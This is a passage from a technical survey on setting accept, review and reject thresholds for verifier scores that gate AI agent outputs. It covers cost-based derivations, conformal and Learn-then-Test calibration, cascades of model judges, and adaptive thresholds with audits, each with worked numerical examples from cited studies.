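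Estimation errors can break the guarantee, and a threshold of 1/α is stricter than necessary for short runs. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore generally recommend a second threshold. They set aside some labelled successful runs, record the highest ratio in each, and choose a threshold that few of these runs reach, with a margin for the limited sample. The false alarm rate then stays below α with a chosen level of confidence. For a 5% rate and 95% confidence, this requires at least 59 successful runs, because with fewer, even the highest recorded ratio might be too low a threshold.

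### What E-valuator achieved in tests

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on two mathematics datasets, three question-answering datasets and a collection of chess games. The verifiers included Claude Haiku 3.5, the chess program Stockfish and a model trained to score reasoning steps. The researchers used 20% of each dataset for fitting and the rest for testing.

On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts, they allowed a false alarm rate of 50%:

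| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated verifier scores | 61% | 84% |
| E-valuator, threshold from labelled runs | 48% | 81% |
| E-valuator, threshold 1/α | 21% | 62% |

The comparison shows that recalibrated scores can exceed the false alarm limit when E-valuator stays within it, although few companies would accept a false alarm rate of 50%. On one mathematics dataset, using E-valuator to stop doubtful runs saved 19% of the tokens but reduced accuracy from 58% to 50%. The raw and recalibrated scores saved less than 5% of the tokens for the same loss of accuracy.

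In these tests, the false alarm rate sometimes exceeded the limit with only 50 labelled runs, but a few hundred were enough to keep it within the limit. In long chess games, the 1/α threshold failed at low values of α because of errors in the estimated ratio.

Sadhuka and colleagues also show why calibration isn't enough to control false alarms. Suppose a perfectly calibrated verifier gives 99,000 runs a score of 0.005 and 1,000 runs a score of 0.5. Then 495 runs in the low group and 500 in the high group succeed. Even a rejection threshold as low as 0.01 would discard 495 of the 995 successful runs.

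The guarantee limits only how often the test stops successful runs by mistake. It doesn't limit the error rate among accepted runs, so a gate still needs a score for the finished output. Suppose 80 of 100 runs succeed, and the test stops 5% of these and 40% of the failing runs. It lets through 76 successful runs and 12 failing ones, so 13.6% of the accepted runs are wrong.

### How many actions to judge at once

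A verifier that checks an agent's plan before it runs can read the actions one at a time or several together. Reading several together takes less compute and leaves fewer verdicts to combine. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested whether it also affects accuracy. They took correct plans for a shop's customer service and for tasks across several apps, and in each plan they replaced one action that changes data with a wrong one that the software would still accept, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer hadn't requested.

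Six language models judged the correct and altered versions separately, in windows of one, two, three, five or eight actions. The changed action always came last, so only the length of the window varied. Han and colleagues subtracted the share of correct plans rejected from the share of wrong plans rejected. This difference, called informedness, is 0 for a verifier that rejects everything and 1 for a perfect one. The results for Llama-3.3-70B on the shop tasks were:

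| Actions read at once | Wrong plans rejected | Correct plans rejected | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 0.04 |

With longer windows, the verifier caught more wrong plans because it came to reject almost everything. All six models did best with windows of one or two actions, in both kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.8 had an informedness of 0.95 on single shop actions, but with eight-action windows it rejected every plan, correct or not. Combining verdicts didn't solve the problem either. A rule that rejected a shop plan if the verifier rejected any of its windows caught every wrong plan but also rejected every correct one.

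Much of the decline came from missing information. The actions in a window have not run yet, so the verifier can't see their results, such as the order details that justify a later exchange. The models rejected the plans despite instructions not to treat a missing result as an error. When Han and colleagues supplied the results, Llama's informedness with eight actions rose from 0.04 to 0.49, still below the 0.60 for two actions. The study is therefore evidence against approving long plans in advance, but it is less informative about verifiers that read a finished run with all its results.

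Short windows require more checks, which create more chances to stop a correct plan. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 3.2% of correct single actions in the shop tasks, but at that rate, eight independent checks would stop about 23% of correct plans at least once. Short windows also use more tokens. Each call used about 655 tokens plus 135 per action, so checking eight actions one by one takes about 6,300 tokens, compared with 1,700 for checking them together.

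## What the accept and reject thresholds say about costs

A score of 0.90 leaves a 10% chance that the output is wrong. Whether a company should use such an output without review depends on what a wrong output costs, what the company loses by discarding a correct one, and what a review costs. The company can calculate both thresholds from estimates of these costs.

### Deriving the thresholds

Suppose the score p is calibrated and the reviewer always decides correctly, which real reviewers don't. Let one review be the unit of cost. F is the cost of accepting a wrong output, and G is the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting a correct output or rejecting a wrong one costs nothing. The expected costs are then:

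- Accept: F · (1 − p)
- Review: 1
- Reject: G · p

The gate should take the cheapest action. Accepting costs no more than a review if F · (1 − p) ≤ 1, and rejecting costs no more than a review if G · p ≤ 1. Solving for p gives both thresholds:

accept threshold = 1 − 1/F

reject threshold = 1/G

Review is cheapest for scores between 1/G and 1 − 1/F. Such scores exist only if 1/F + 1/G < 1. Otherwise review is never the cheapest option, and the gate needs only one threshold, F / (F + G), where accepting and rejecting cost the same. With F = 3 and G = 1.2, for example, that threshold is 0.71, and even there accepting or rejecting costs only 0.86 times as much as a review.

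F is the extra cost of using a wrong output compared with rejecting it. F excludes the work of redoing the output, because a rejection would cause that work too. G covers another run of the agent, another check and the delay. If nobody redoes the work, G is the full value of the output.

### The costs behind 0.95 and 0.70

An accept threshold of 0.95 implies that F = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, so an accepted error costs as much as 20 reviews. A reject threshold of 0.70 implies that G = 1 / 0.70, or about 1.43 reviews. The three claims in the market report then have these expected costs, in reviews:

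| Claim | Score | Accept | Review | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader sold 41,000 units | 0.98 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Sales grew by 12% | 0.82 | 3.60 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Supplier left the market | 0.40 | 12.00 | 1 | 0.57 |

Such a low G fits only work that costs little to redo. It also means that reviewers add little. Reviewing the growth claim instead of rejecting it saves only 0.17 of the cost of a review, and the saving reaches at most 0.36, just below 0.95. If a review cost a third more and the other costs stayed the same, the review band would disappear, and the best gate would have a single threshold at about 0.93.

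The implied dollar costs depend on what the gate acts on. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and needs five minutes for a claim, a review costs $5, and the thresholds imply that an accepted error costs $100 and a lost correct claim about $7. If the same thresholds apply to whole reports that take two hours to review, the implied costs are $2,400 for an accepted error and about $171 for a lost correct report. A company that uses the same thresholds for both implicitly assumes that a wrong report costs it 24 times as much as a wrong claim.

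F and G vary independently, so a gate can combine any accept threshold from the left half of this table with any reject threshold from the right half, as long as a review band remains:

| F | Accept threshold | G | Reject threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 100 | 0.01 |

Suppose an agent spends a night and $50 of computing on a data analysis that a person can review for $5. Losing a correct analysis costs at least ten times as much as a review, so the gate should reject the analysis only if it scores 0.10 or below. With a reject threshold of 0.70, the gate would discard some analyses that are more likely right than wrong, just to save $5 on each review.

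A company that buys a verifier with a preset threshold can use the same arithmetic to work out what error cost the threshold assumes. An accept threshold of 0.80 implies that an error costs as much as five reviews, which may be far too low for a bank and too high for a team that collects ideas.

### Yao's three-way decision rules

The formulas above are a special case of rules that Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, developed from rough set theory. This theory describes a category by the objects that certainly belong to it and those that possibly do. Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, give the general version, in which each action has one cost if the output is correct and another if it is wrong. Write A, V and R for the costs of accepting, reviewing and rejecting, with a subscript 1 for a correct output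 and 0 for a wrong one:

accept threshold = (A₀ − V₀) / ((A₀ − V₀) + (V₁ − A₁))

reject threshold = (V₀ − R₀) / ((V₀ − R₀) + (R₁ − V₁))

The rules require that reviewing an output costs at least as much as the right action and less than the wrong one, and that the accept threshold is above the reject threshold. If the right action costs 0 (A₁ = R₀ = 0), review costs 1 (V₁ = V₀ = 1), accepting a wrong output costs F (A₀ = F) and rejecting a correct one costs G (R₁ = G), the accept and reject thresholds are again 1 − 1/F and 1/G.

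Liu and colleagues apply the rules to oil exploration, with illustrative revenues and costs for several types of oilfield. The options are to invest, to analyse the field further, or not to invest. At a 50% chance of oil, the rules recommend investing in one type of field, analysing a second type further, and not investing in a third. For the first type, a successful investment earns $15 million, and if there were no oil, the money would earn $5 million elsewhere. For the third, a successful investment earns $8 million, and the money would earn $15 million elsewhere. The accept threshold is 0.38 for the first type and 0.65 for the third.

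*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies Yao's approach to robots that receive instructions in ordinary language. The robot can execute an instruction, ask a question about it or refuse it. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one costs 4, and asking an unnecessary question costs 1. Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2, because an insistent person might get the robot to carry it out. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19 (about 0.947) and refuses it when that probability is below 0.40.

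The upper threshold is close to 0.95, since an unsafe execution also has a cost of 20 here. But Derner describes the costs as a preference rather than an estimate, and the higher cost of refusing a clear instruction moves the lower threshold well below 0.70. The thresholds also depend on the possible fault. Trying an instruction that the robot might be unable to carry out does less harm and has a cost of only 3, so a probability above 2/3 is enough to try it.

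Derner tested the gate on written instructions with three small language models. On household instructions, the gate's average cost was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, including a prompt that listed the costs. The gate's cost was significantly lower in all 18 comparisons there, but in only 9 of 18 in two new robot settings and 10 of 18 on an outside benchmark. It executed none of 142 unsafe instructions, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of about 2%.

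A score that takes only a few values may never reach a high accept threshold. One version of the gate used only a vote among ten sampled answers, and the vote was often unanimous. Calibration gives all unanimous votes the same probability, and if that probability is below the accept threshold of 0.947, the robot never executes anything. This happened with two of the six model configurations. With these two, the vote-only gate cost 0.49 per instruction on the outside benchmark, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for the version that also used graded ratings. A company that raises F to 1,000 may also find that no score reaches its accept threshold.

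### Why two thresholds are enough, and when they save money

A company could imagine more complicated rules, such as reviewing some high scores at random or accepting two separate ranges of scores. The theorem that Kiyani and colleagues prove covers every rule that turns a score into one of the three actions. Their optimal rule minimises

share reviewed + λ₁ · false acceptance rate + λ₂ · share of correct outputs rejected

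where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the company chooses. They assume that the score is calibrated at every value. The expected cost of each action then depends only on p, and the best rule picks the cheapest action at each score. As p rises, the cost of accepting falls in a straight line and the cost of rejecting rises in one, while the cost of a review stays at 1. Rejection can therefore be cheapest only at the low end and acceptance only at the high end.

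Their thresholds match the ones above with F = λ₁ / (1 − b) and G = λ₂ / b, where b is the base rate. The weights are divided because λ₁ and λ₂ apply to error rates, whereas F and G are costs per error. With a base rate of 0.80, weights of λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1.14 give thresholds of 0.95 and 0.70. If harder work lowers the agent's base rate to 0.50, the same weights give 0.875 and 0.44, although a single error costs as much as before. A company that knows what one error costs should therefore fix F and G and keep the same thresholds when the base rate changes, provided that the scores remain calibrated.

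Under the same assumption, the average cost per output is the average of the smallest of 1, F · (1 − p) and G · p. Sharper scores can lower this cost. Take F = 20, G = 1.43 and a base rate of 0.80. With the useless verifier from the first section, which scores every claim 0.80, the cost is 100 reviews per hundred claims. With a calibrated verifier that scores 80 of the claims 0.98 and the other 20 0.08, the base rate is the same but the cost falls to about 34 reviews.

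Kiyani and colleagues measure sharpness by the average distance of the scores from 0.5. This average was 0.467 on easy mathematics problems, close to the maximum of 0.5, and 0.358 on hard ones. When costs are unequal, this measure can overstate how useful a verifier is. For example, a score of 0.90 is far from 0.5 but still goes to human review at F = 20.

Miscalibrated scores understate the cost of gating the hundred claims from the first section. With F = 20 and G = 1.43, the 3 accepted errors cost as much as 60 reviews, the 25 claims in the review band cost 25, and the 4 correct claims that were rejected cost about 6, for a total of 91. The total calculated from the scores alone is 58. Most of the difference comes from the claims scored 0.98, which are wrong more than 2% of the time.

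Reviewing all hundred claims would cost 100, so this gate saves the cost of only about 9 reviews, or about $46 at $5 per review, before the cost of the verifier. DeepFact-Eval, the research verifier described earlier, would cost $116 for a hundred sentences. The verifier's cost doesn't affect the thresholds, because the company pays it whatever the outcome, but it can make the gate more expensive than reviewing everything.

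### How designers choose thresholds

Most designers don't derive their thresholds from costs. Derner compares eleven earlier systems that let an agent act, ask or refuse, or choose between similar actions. Seven don't use costs to set thresholds at all, and four do so only in part, for example by searching for the threshold with the lowest loss or by adding a separate limit on risk. None of the works discussed here derives the threshold pair 0.95 and 0.70.

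Telling the language model the penalties for errors is a poor substitute for calculating the thresholds. Derner cites earlier studies in which stated penalties barely changed how often models declined to answer, or changed it in the right direction but by far too little.

*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) adjusts the accept threshold to the stakes without quantifying the harm from errors. The system collects public data on how batteries age, and language-model agents extract facts about each dataset from web pages and papers. The agent must supply an exact quotation and a confidence score for every value, and ordinary code removes any value whose quotation doesn't appear in the source. Fields that identify a dataset, such as the battery's chemistry and nominal capacity, have a high threshold, so a person almost always reviews them. Descriptive fields with lower stakes have a lower threshold.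 The paper doesn't give the threshold values.

This fits the cost formula, because F differs between fields. A wrong chemistry affects every later analysis that uses the dataset, while a wrong brand name may affect none. Similarly, the company could set a higher accept threshold in the market report for claims its decision depends on than for background facts.

BatteryLake has no reject threshold, so every value below the accept threshold goes to a person. In the cost formula, a reject threshold of zero means that G is infinite, as if no saving could justify losing a correct value. That may be a reasonable approximation for a permanent public collection, where a lost value may never be replaced. For a report that the agent can rewrite in a minute, having no reject threshold would waste the reviewer's time on claims that are almost certainly wrong.

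Zhu and colleagues propose setting a target for the residual error, the share of all values that the system wrongly accepts, and choosing the threshold that meets it with the least review. This avoids having to assign a cost to an error, but the system can meet the target on average while accepting values it should send to review. Suppose 95 of 100 values have a calibrated score of 0.99 and five have 0.60. Accepting all of them leaves an expected 2.95 errors, which meets a target of 3%. Yet at F = 20, accepting a value scored 0.60 has an expected cost of eight reviews, compared with one for reviewing it.

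### Putting a price on an error

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express costs in money. The user sets a price of error, which is the most they would pay to avoid one wrong answer, and similar prices for delay and for getting no answer. The total cost of an answer is the fee for running the model plus whichever of these prices apply. The best threshold has the lowest average total cost on labelled questions. A company can calculate F for a gate by dividing the price of error by the price of a review.

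Their worked example is medical diagnosis. They take the average malpractice payout as $500,000 and assume that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, that two thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a lawsuit is then

(2/3 · 1/100,000) / (1/100) = 1/1,500

and the expected payout per error is $333. Elsewhere in the same example, Zellinger and Thomson put the price at about $1,000.

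If a doctor's review costs $10, a price of $333 per error gives an accept threshold of 0.97, and $1,000 gives 0.99. The threshold is sensitive to rough guesses about the error rate. If one diagnosis in 20 is wrong, with the other figures unchanged, the price falls to $67 and the threshold to 0.85. More errors by doctors would therefore make the gate more lenient, because the same number of lawsuits is spread over more errors.

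A larger problem is that the calculation counts only what the hospital pays. Most patients who receive a wrong diagnosis never sue, and the harm to them isn't included in the price. Including it could raise F many times, so a hospital must decide whose losses count before it can calculate a threshold. When the price is uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson recommend finding the best choice for a range of prices, because the same choice is often best across much of the range.

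They tested cascades with their method. In a cascade, a cheaper model answers first and passes the question to a stronger model if its confidence is below a threshold. This resembles a gate with an accept threshold and a second model in place of the reviewer. They set the threshold on 250 difficult mathematics questions and tested it on another 250, with the open model Qwen3 235B as the stronger one. When delay cost nothing, using the stronger model for every question was generally better than a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. This break-even error cost rose to $10 when they priced waiting time at $30 an hour, and to $1,000 at $600 an hour.

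The cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B did much better than the others. That model was less accurate than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but better at detecting its own errors. The cascade beat the stronger model alone for most combinations of prices, including those where an error cost up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have biased the results in its favour, although Zellinger and Thomson expect the effect to be small because the grader was given the reference answers.

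Even the reasoning models in this test cost about $0.01 to $0.10 per question, far less than a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A company whose reviewers are overloaded may therefore save more by paying for a stronger agent or a verifier with sharper scores than by lowering the accept threshold. If costs haven't changed, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 means accepting outputs whose expected error cost is up to that of two reviews, to save one review each.

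## Setting thresholds from labelled data

The cost formulas assume calibrated scores and known costs, and a company may have neither. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver, where errors and interruptions are hard to price. They set a target error rate instead. A company can find a threshold that meets such a target by labelling a sample of outputs. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but correct outputs should tend to score higher than wrong ones.

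### The simple procedure and its flaw

The company draws a random sample of past outputs, has people label each one as correct or wrong, and sorts them by score. It then chooses the lowest threshold at which the accepted outputs reach the target accuracy, because a lower threshold accepts more outputs.

The accuracy measured this way is usually too high, because the company chose a threshold that did well on this sample partly by luck. Suppose 8% of all outputs above a threshold are wrong, and the sample contains 50 outputs above it. There is a 23% chance that at most two of the 50 are wrong, an observed error rate of 4% or less. If the company tried five such thresholds on five separate samples, there would be a 72% chance of seeing an error rate this low at least once. Thresholds tested on the same sample share many outputs, so the effect is smaller, but the measured accuracy is still usually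 too high.

Kiyani and colleagues avoid the problem by correcting thresholds while the gate runs, as described below. A simpler check is to choose the threshold on one part of the sample and test it on the rest. Alves and Vermeersch divided their answers into ten parts, chose each threshold on nine and tested it on the tenth. The classifier that uses the model's internal state still met every accuracy target. A classifier that uses only the text, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached 94.2%, so 5.8% of the answers it accepted were wrong, almost twice the intended 3%.

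### How many labelled outputs are enough

A separate test sample also has to be large enough. If 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, the chance of finding no error among n independent ones is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 accepted outputs without an error support the statement "at most 5% are wrong" at 95% confidence. For "at most 1%", the calculation uses 0.99ⁿ and gives 299. Each error found raises the number required:

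| Errors found | Accepted outputs needed for "at most 5%" | Accepted outputs needed for "at most 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

Of the hundred claims in the first section, 59 were accepted, and 3 of those were wrong. The observed error rate among accepted claims is therefore 5.1%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 12.6%.

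A company should plan to label more than the minimum of 59 outputs. If 3% of accepted outputs are wrong, the gate meets a 5% target, but there is only a 17% chance that 59 accepted outputs will contain no errors. The outputs also have to be independent, so 59 claims from three reports are not enough.

### Testing several thresholds on one sample

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method chooses a threshold and guarantees its error rate with the same labelled sample. It sorts the outputs by score and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the gate accepts m outputs at that threshold and e of them are wrong, the method solves this equation for b:

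Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m outputs. The solution b is an upper limit on the error rate among accepted outputs, and δ is the allowed chance that the true rate exceeds it. If b is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one, halving the remaining range each time. With 5,000 outputs this takes 13 steps. The method divides δ by the number of steps so that the chance that any of the limits is wrong stays below δ.

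Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on an image classifier that was right 93.5% of the time. They used about 5,000 labelled images to set the thresholds and another 5,000 to test them, with δ = 0.001. With a target error rate of 1%, the method accepted 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of those were wrong. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0%, and 4.9% of those were wrong.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a more general approach that treats each threshold as a hypothesis to disprove:

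1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. For each one, assume that its error rate is above the target.
3. Calculate a p-value, which for the accepted error rate can be the chance of finding so few errors if the true rate were exactly the target.
4. Keep the thresholds whose p-values are low enough, with an adjustment for the number of tests.

The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing is usually less strict. It starts at the highest threshold, compares each p-value with the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It doesn't need to divide δ because the first bad threshold it tests has at most a δ chance of passing, and if that threshold fails, no others are tested.

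The following invented example has 500 labelled claims, a target of at most 5% wrong among the accepted ones, and δ = 0.05:

| Accept threshold | Claims accepted | Wrong | Share wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0.017 |
| 0.98 | 140 | 2 | 1.4% | 0.027 |
| 0.97 | 190 | 4 | 2.1% | 0.037 |
| 0.95 | 240 | 8 | 3.3% | 0.148 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 14 | 4.7% | 0.463 |
| 0.85 | 340 | 21 | 6.2% | 0.87 |

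The first p-value is 0.95⁸⁰, or 0.017. The simple procedure would set the threshold at 0.90, where 4.7% of the accepted claims are wrong, and accept 60% of all claims. Fixed-sequence testing passes 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 but stops at 0.95, so the threshold is 0.97 and the gate accepts 38% of them. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and no threshold passes.

Labelling more claims recovers some of the lost coverage. If the company labelled 2,500 claims and all the shares stayed the same, a threshold of 0.95 would also pass, and the gate would accept 48% of claims. A threshold of 0.90 would still fail, because 4.7% is too close to 5%.

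Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend the approach to several error rates and several settings at once. A company can therefore set both of a gate's thresholds together, with one target for the accepted error rate and another for the share of correct outputs that the gate rejects.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a weaker guarantee that needs fewer labels. Each labelled output gets a loss, for example 1 if it is wrong and accepted and 0 otherwise. The average loss R(λ) at threshold λ is then the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted. With n labelled outputs, a highest possible loss B and a target α, the method takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

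(n / (n + 1)) · R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

This adds one imaginary output with the worst possible loss to the sample and requires the average loss to stay within the target. In the example above, suppose the company wants at most 3% of all claims to be both wrong and accepted. At a threshold of 0.90, this average is (14 + 1)/501 = 2.99%, so the threshold passes. At 0.85, it is 4.4%, so the threshold fails.

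The gate accepts 60% of claims at 0.90, so errors amounting to 3% of all claims amount to 5% of the accepted ones. The target is about as strict as before, but the threshold is 0.90 instead of 0.97 because this method guarantees only an average error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected loss is an average over both the new case and the labelled sample. If many companies each drew a sample and set a threshold, their average error rate would be within the target, but many of them could exceed it. *Learn then Test* limits the share of companies that exceed it to δ.

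The method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. The error rate among accepted outputs doesn't meet this requirement, because a higher threshold can exclude correct outputs and leave a larger share of wrong ones. One remedy in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) is to replace each case's loss with its highest loss at any stricter threshold. This keeps the guarantee for small samples but makes the gate more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof relies on stability, meaning that adding one case changes the result little, and extends the guarantee to other stable methods.

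### Deleting claims until the rest meets the target

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies a related method to whole answers. The method deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, and sets the threshold so that, with a given probability, all the remaining claims are correct.

For each labelled answer, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes all wrong claims. If the market report's only wrong claim is the one about the supplier's departure, which scored 0.40, a threshold just above 0.40 is enough. If the sales figure, which scored 0.98, is wrong, the threshold must be above 0.98, and no claims remain. For n labelled answers and a target probability of 1 − α, the method sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 labelled reports and a target of 95%, this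 is the 95th. The threshold needed for a new report of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the chosen threshold has a 95% chance of removing all the new report's wrong claims.

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested the method on answers that take up to three rounds of search, where each query can depend on earlier results. They used two language models and 60 questions from each of three datasets. A claim's score depended on how similar a retrieved document was to both the question and the claim.

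| | No deletion | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported claim | 56–76% | 89–91% | 96–97% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 20–60% | 4–31% |
| Answers with any claim left | 100% | 32–78% | 10–51% |

The ranges cover the six combinations of model and dataset. The method met its targets largely by deleting whole answers, since an empty answer contains no unsupported claim and counts as a success. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, only 9.7% of the answers had any claim left at the 95% target, and 28% of those still contained an unsupported claim.

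The small sample made the deletion more severe. Rehman and Yeh used 30 questions to set each threshold. For a 95% target, the rule then takes the highest of the 30 per-question thresholds, so the single worst question determined how much the method deleted from every answer. The similarity score is also a weak verifier, because a false claim can closely resemble a relevant document.

Deletion can also damage an argument by removing a step that a later claim relies on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that the original method treats an output as factual if the reference facts imply each remaining claim, even if the claims no longer fit together. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead samples new answers in which the model's claims have high scores. It reports more useful answers than deletion produces at the same target,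 especially when the claims depend on each other.

### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and accepts its verdict only when its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, the pair goes to a stronger model. The system starts with Mistral-7B, a small model, then tries GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4. If none of them is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a company could send the pair to a person.

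Each judge estimates its confidence by judging a pair five times and averaging the probabilities. Each time, it imitates a different person, using five examples of that person's preferences. Jung and colleagues then set a threshold for each judge by fixed-sequence testing on 500 labelled pairs, with δ = 0.1. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data and counted how often the verdicts' rate of agreement with the human majority reached the target, which was 90% for summaries and 85% for chatbot answers.

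| How the threshold was set | Summaries judged | Splits that met the target | Chatbot pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, simple procedure | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Setting the threshold equal to the target almost never met the target for the chatbot answers, because it assumes calibrated scores and these weren't calibrated. The simple procedure met the target about half the time, as expected for a threshold placed right at the limit. Fixed-sequence testing met it in about 91% of splits, close to the 90% guarantee set by δ = 0.1. Coverage hardly changed, but fixed-sequence testing also used different judges, so the table doesn't show how much the guarantee alone affects coverage.

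Imitating five people per judge instead of one increased coverage only slightly. With one, the system judged 60.9% of the chatbot pairs at about two thirds of the cost of using GPT-4 for every pair. With five, it judged 63.2% at almost three times that cost.

### Flagging unsupported citations at a chosen rate

Goo and colleagues use labels to control how many unsupported citations their verifier catches. They take n citations that people have labelled as unsupported, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The system flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 places in the order, so the system catches it with probability at least 1 − α, and the false acceptance rate is at most α on average.

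The additional 1 matters when there are few labels. With 25 labelled citations and a target of 90%, the rule takes the 24th score, which caught 92% of unsupported citations in tests. Using the sample's plain 90% point caught only 85%. The difference disappeared by about 200 labels.

The same argument applies to a reject threshold. If the threshold is the fifth-lowest score among 99 labelled correct outputs, rejecting only new outputs that score below it loses at most 5% of correct outputs on average.

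Goo and colleagues calibrated the rule on QASA, a dataset of questions about research papers, with 1,375 supported and 1,375 unsupported pairs. On parts of the dataset not used for calibration, the catch rates matched the targets of 90%, 94% and 98%. With the 90% target, the system flagged about 3% of citations from one research agent and 6% from another.

However, the unsupported pairs in QASA are easy to recognise because they join a claim to an unrelated passage from the same paper. The verifier gave them an average score of 0.20, compared with 0.50 for unsupported claims from SciFact, a human-labelled dataset whose passages are on the right topic. The threshold that caught 90% of the unsupported QASA pairs caught only 37% of the unsupported SciFact claims. Calibrating on these harder cases restores the guarantee but flags more citations, so the review load may rise above the current 3%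 to 6%.

### Selective Strong Verification

All the methods so far fix the threshold before the gate goes into use. Kiyani and colleagues propose a method called Selective Strong Verification, which keeps adjusting both thresholds. The theorem on two thresholds in the previous section assumes calibrated scores, but this method doesn't. The company sets a target α for the false acceptance rate and β for the share of correct outputs that the gate rejects. For each output, the method works as follows:

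1. If the score is between the thresholds, a strong check, such as human review, decides.
2. If the score is above the accept threshold, the gate usually accepts the output, but with a small probability it orders a strong check first. It audits outputs below the reject threshold in the same way.
3. After a strong check, the method adjusts the thresholds. Without one, they stay where they are.

Only wrong outputs move the accept threshold:

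- wrong and above the accept threshold: raise it by η · (1 − α) / q
- wrong and not above it: lower it by η · α / q

Here η is the step size and q is the probability that the output received a strong check, which is 1 in the review band. Dividing by q lets one audited output stand for the similar ones that nobody checked. Correct outputs move the reject threshold in the same way, down if they fall below it and up otherwise, and the two thresholds can't cross.

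Suppose α = 0.05, η = 0.001, and the gate audits one in ten accepted outputs. Of 100 wrong outputs, 5 score above the accept threshold and 95 fall in the review band. Audits catch an average of 0.5 of the 5 accepted errors, which raises the threshold by 0.5 × 0.0095 = 0.00475. The 95 errors in the review band lower it by 95 × 0.00005 = 0.00475. These changes cancel, so the threshold settles where 5% of wrong outputs are accepted.

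Without audits, accepted errors go undetected, so nothing can raise the accept threshold. Every error that reviewers find in the review band lowers it, and every correct output they find there raises the reject threshold. The review band shrinks until the thresholds meet and reviewers no longer check any outputs. Rejected outputs also need auditing, because only audits can show that the gate is discarding correct work.

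Kiyani and colleagues prove that each error rate exceeds its target by at most an allowance, regardless of which outputs arrive or how poor the verifier is. This allowance shrinks slowly. With η = 0.01, a 10% audit rate and 95% confidence, their formula gives 43 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs and about 3 after 100,000. Auditing more often reduces the allowance but requires more reviews. The experiments are more encouraging, with error rates settling near their 15% targets in mathematics and Sudoku.

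In Sudoku, a language model filled in one digit at a time, and the gate decided on each digit:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| No strong checks | 33.6% | 0 |

With both targets at 1%, the gate used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the gate reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem. Checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8 checks per problem, so the gate used 29% fewer checks and lost 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The verifier's scores were less decisive on these problems, and each gain in accuracy required a roughly proportional increase in checks.

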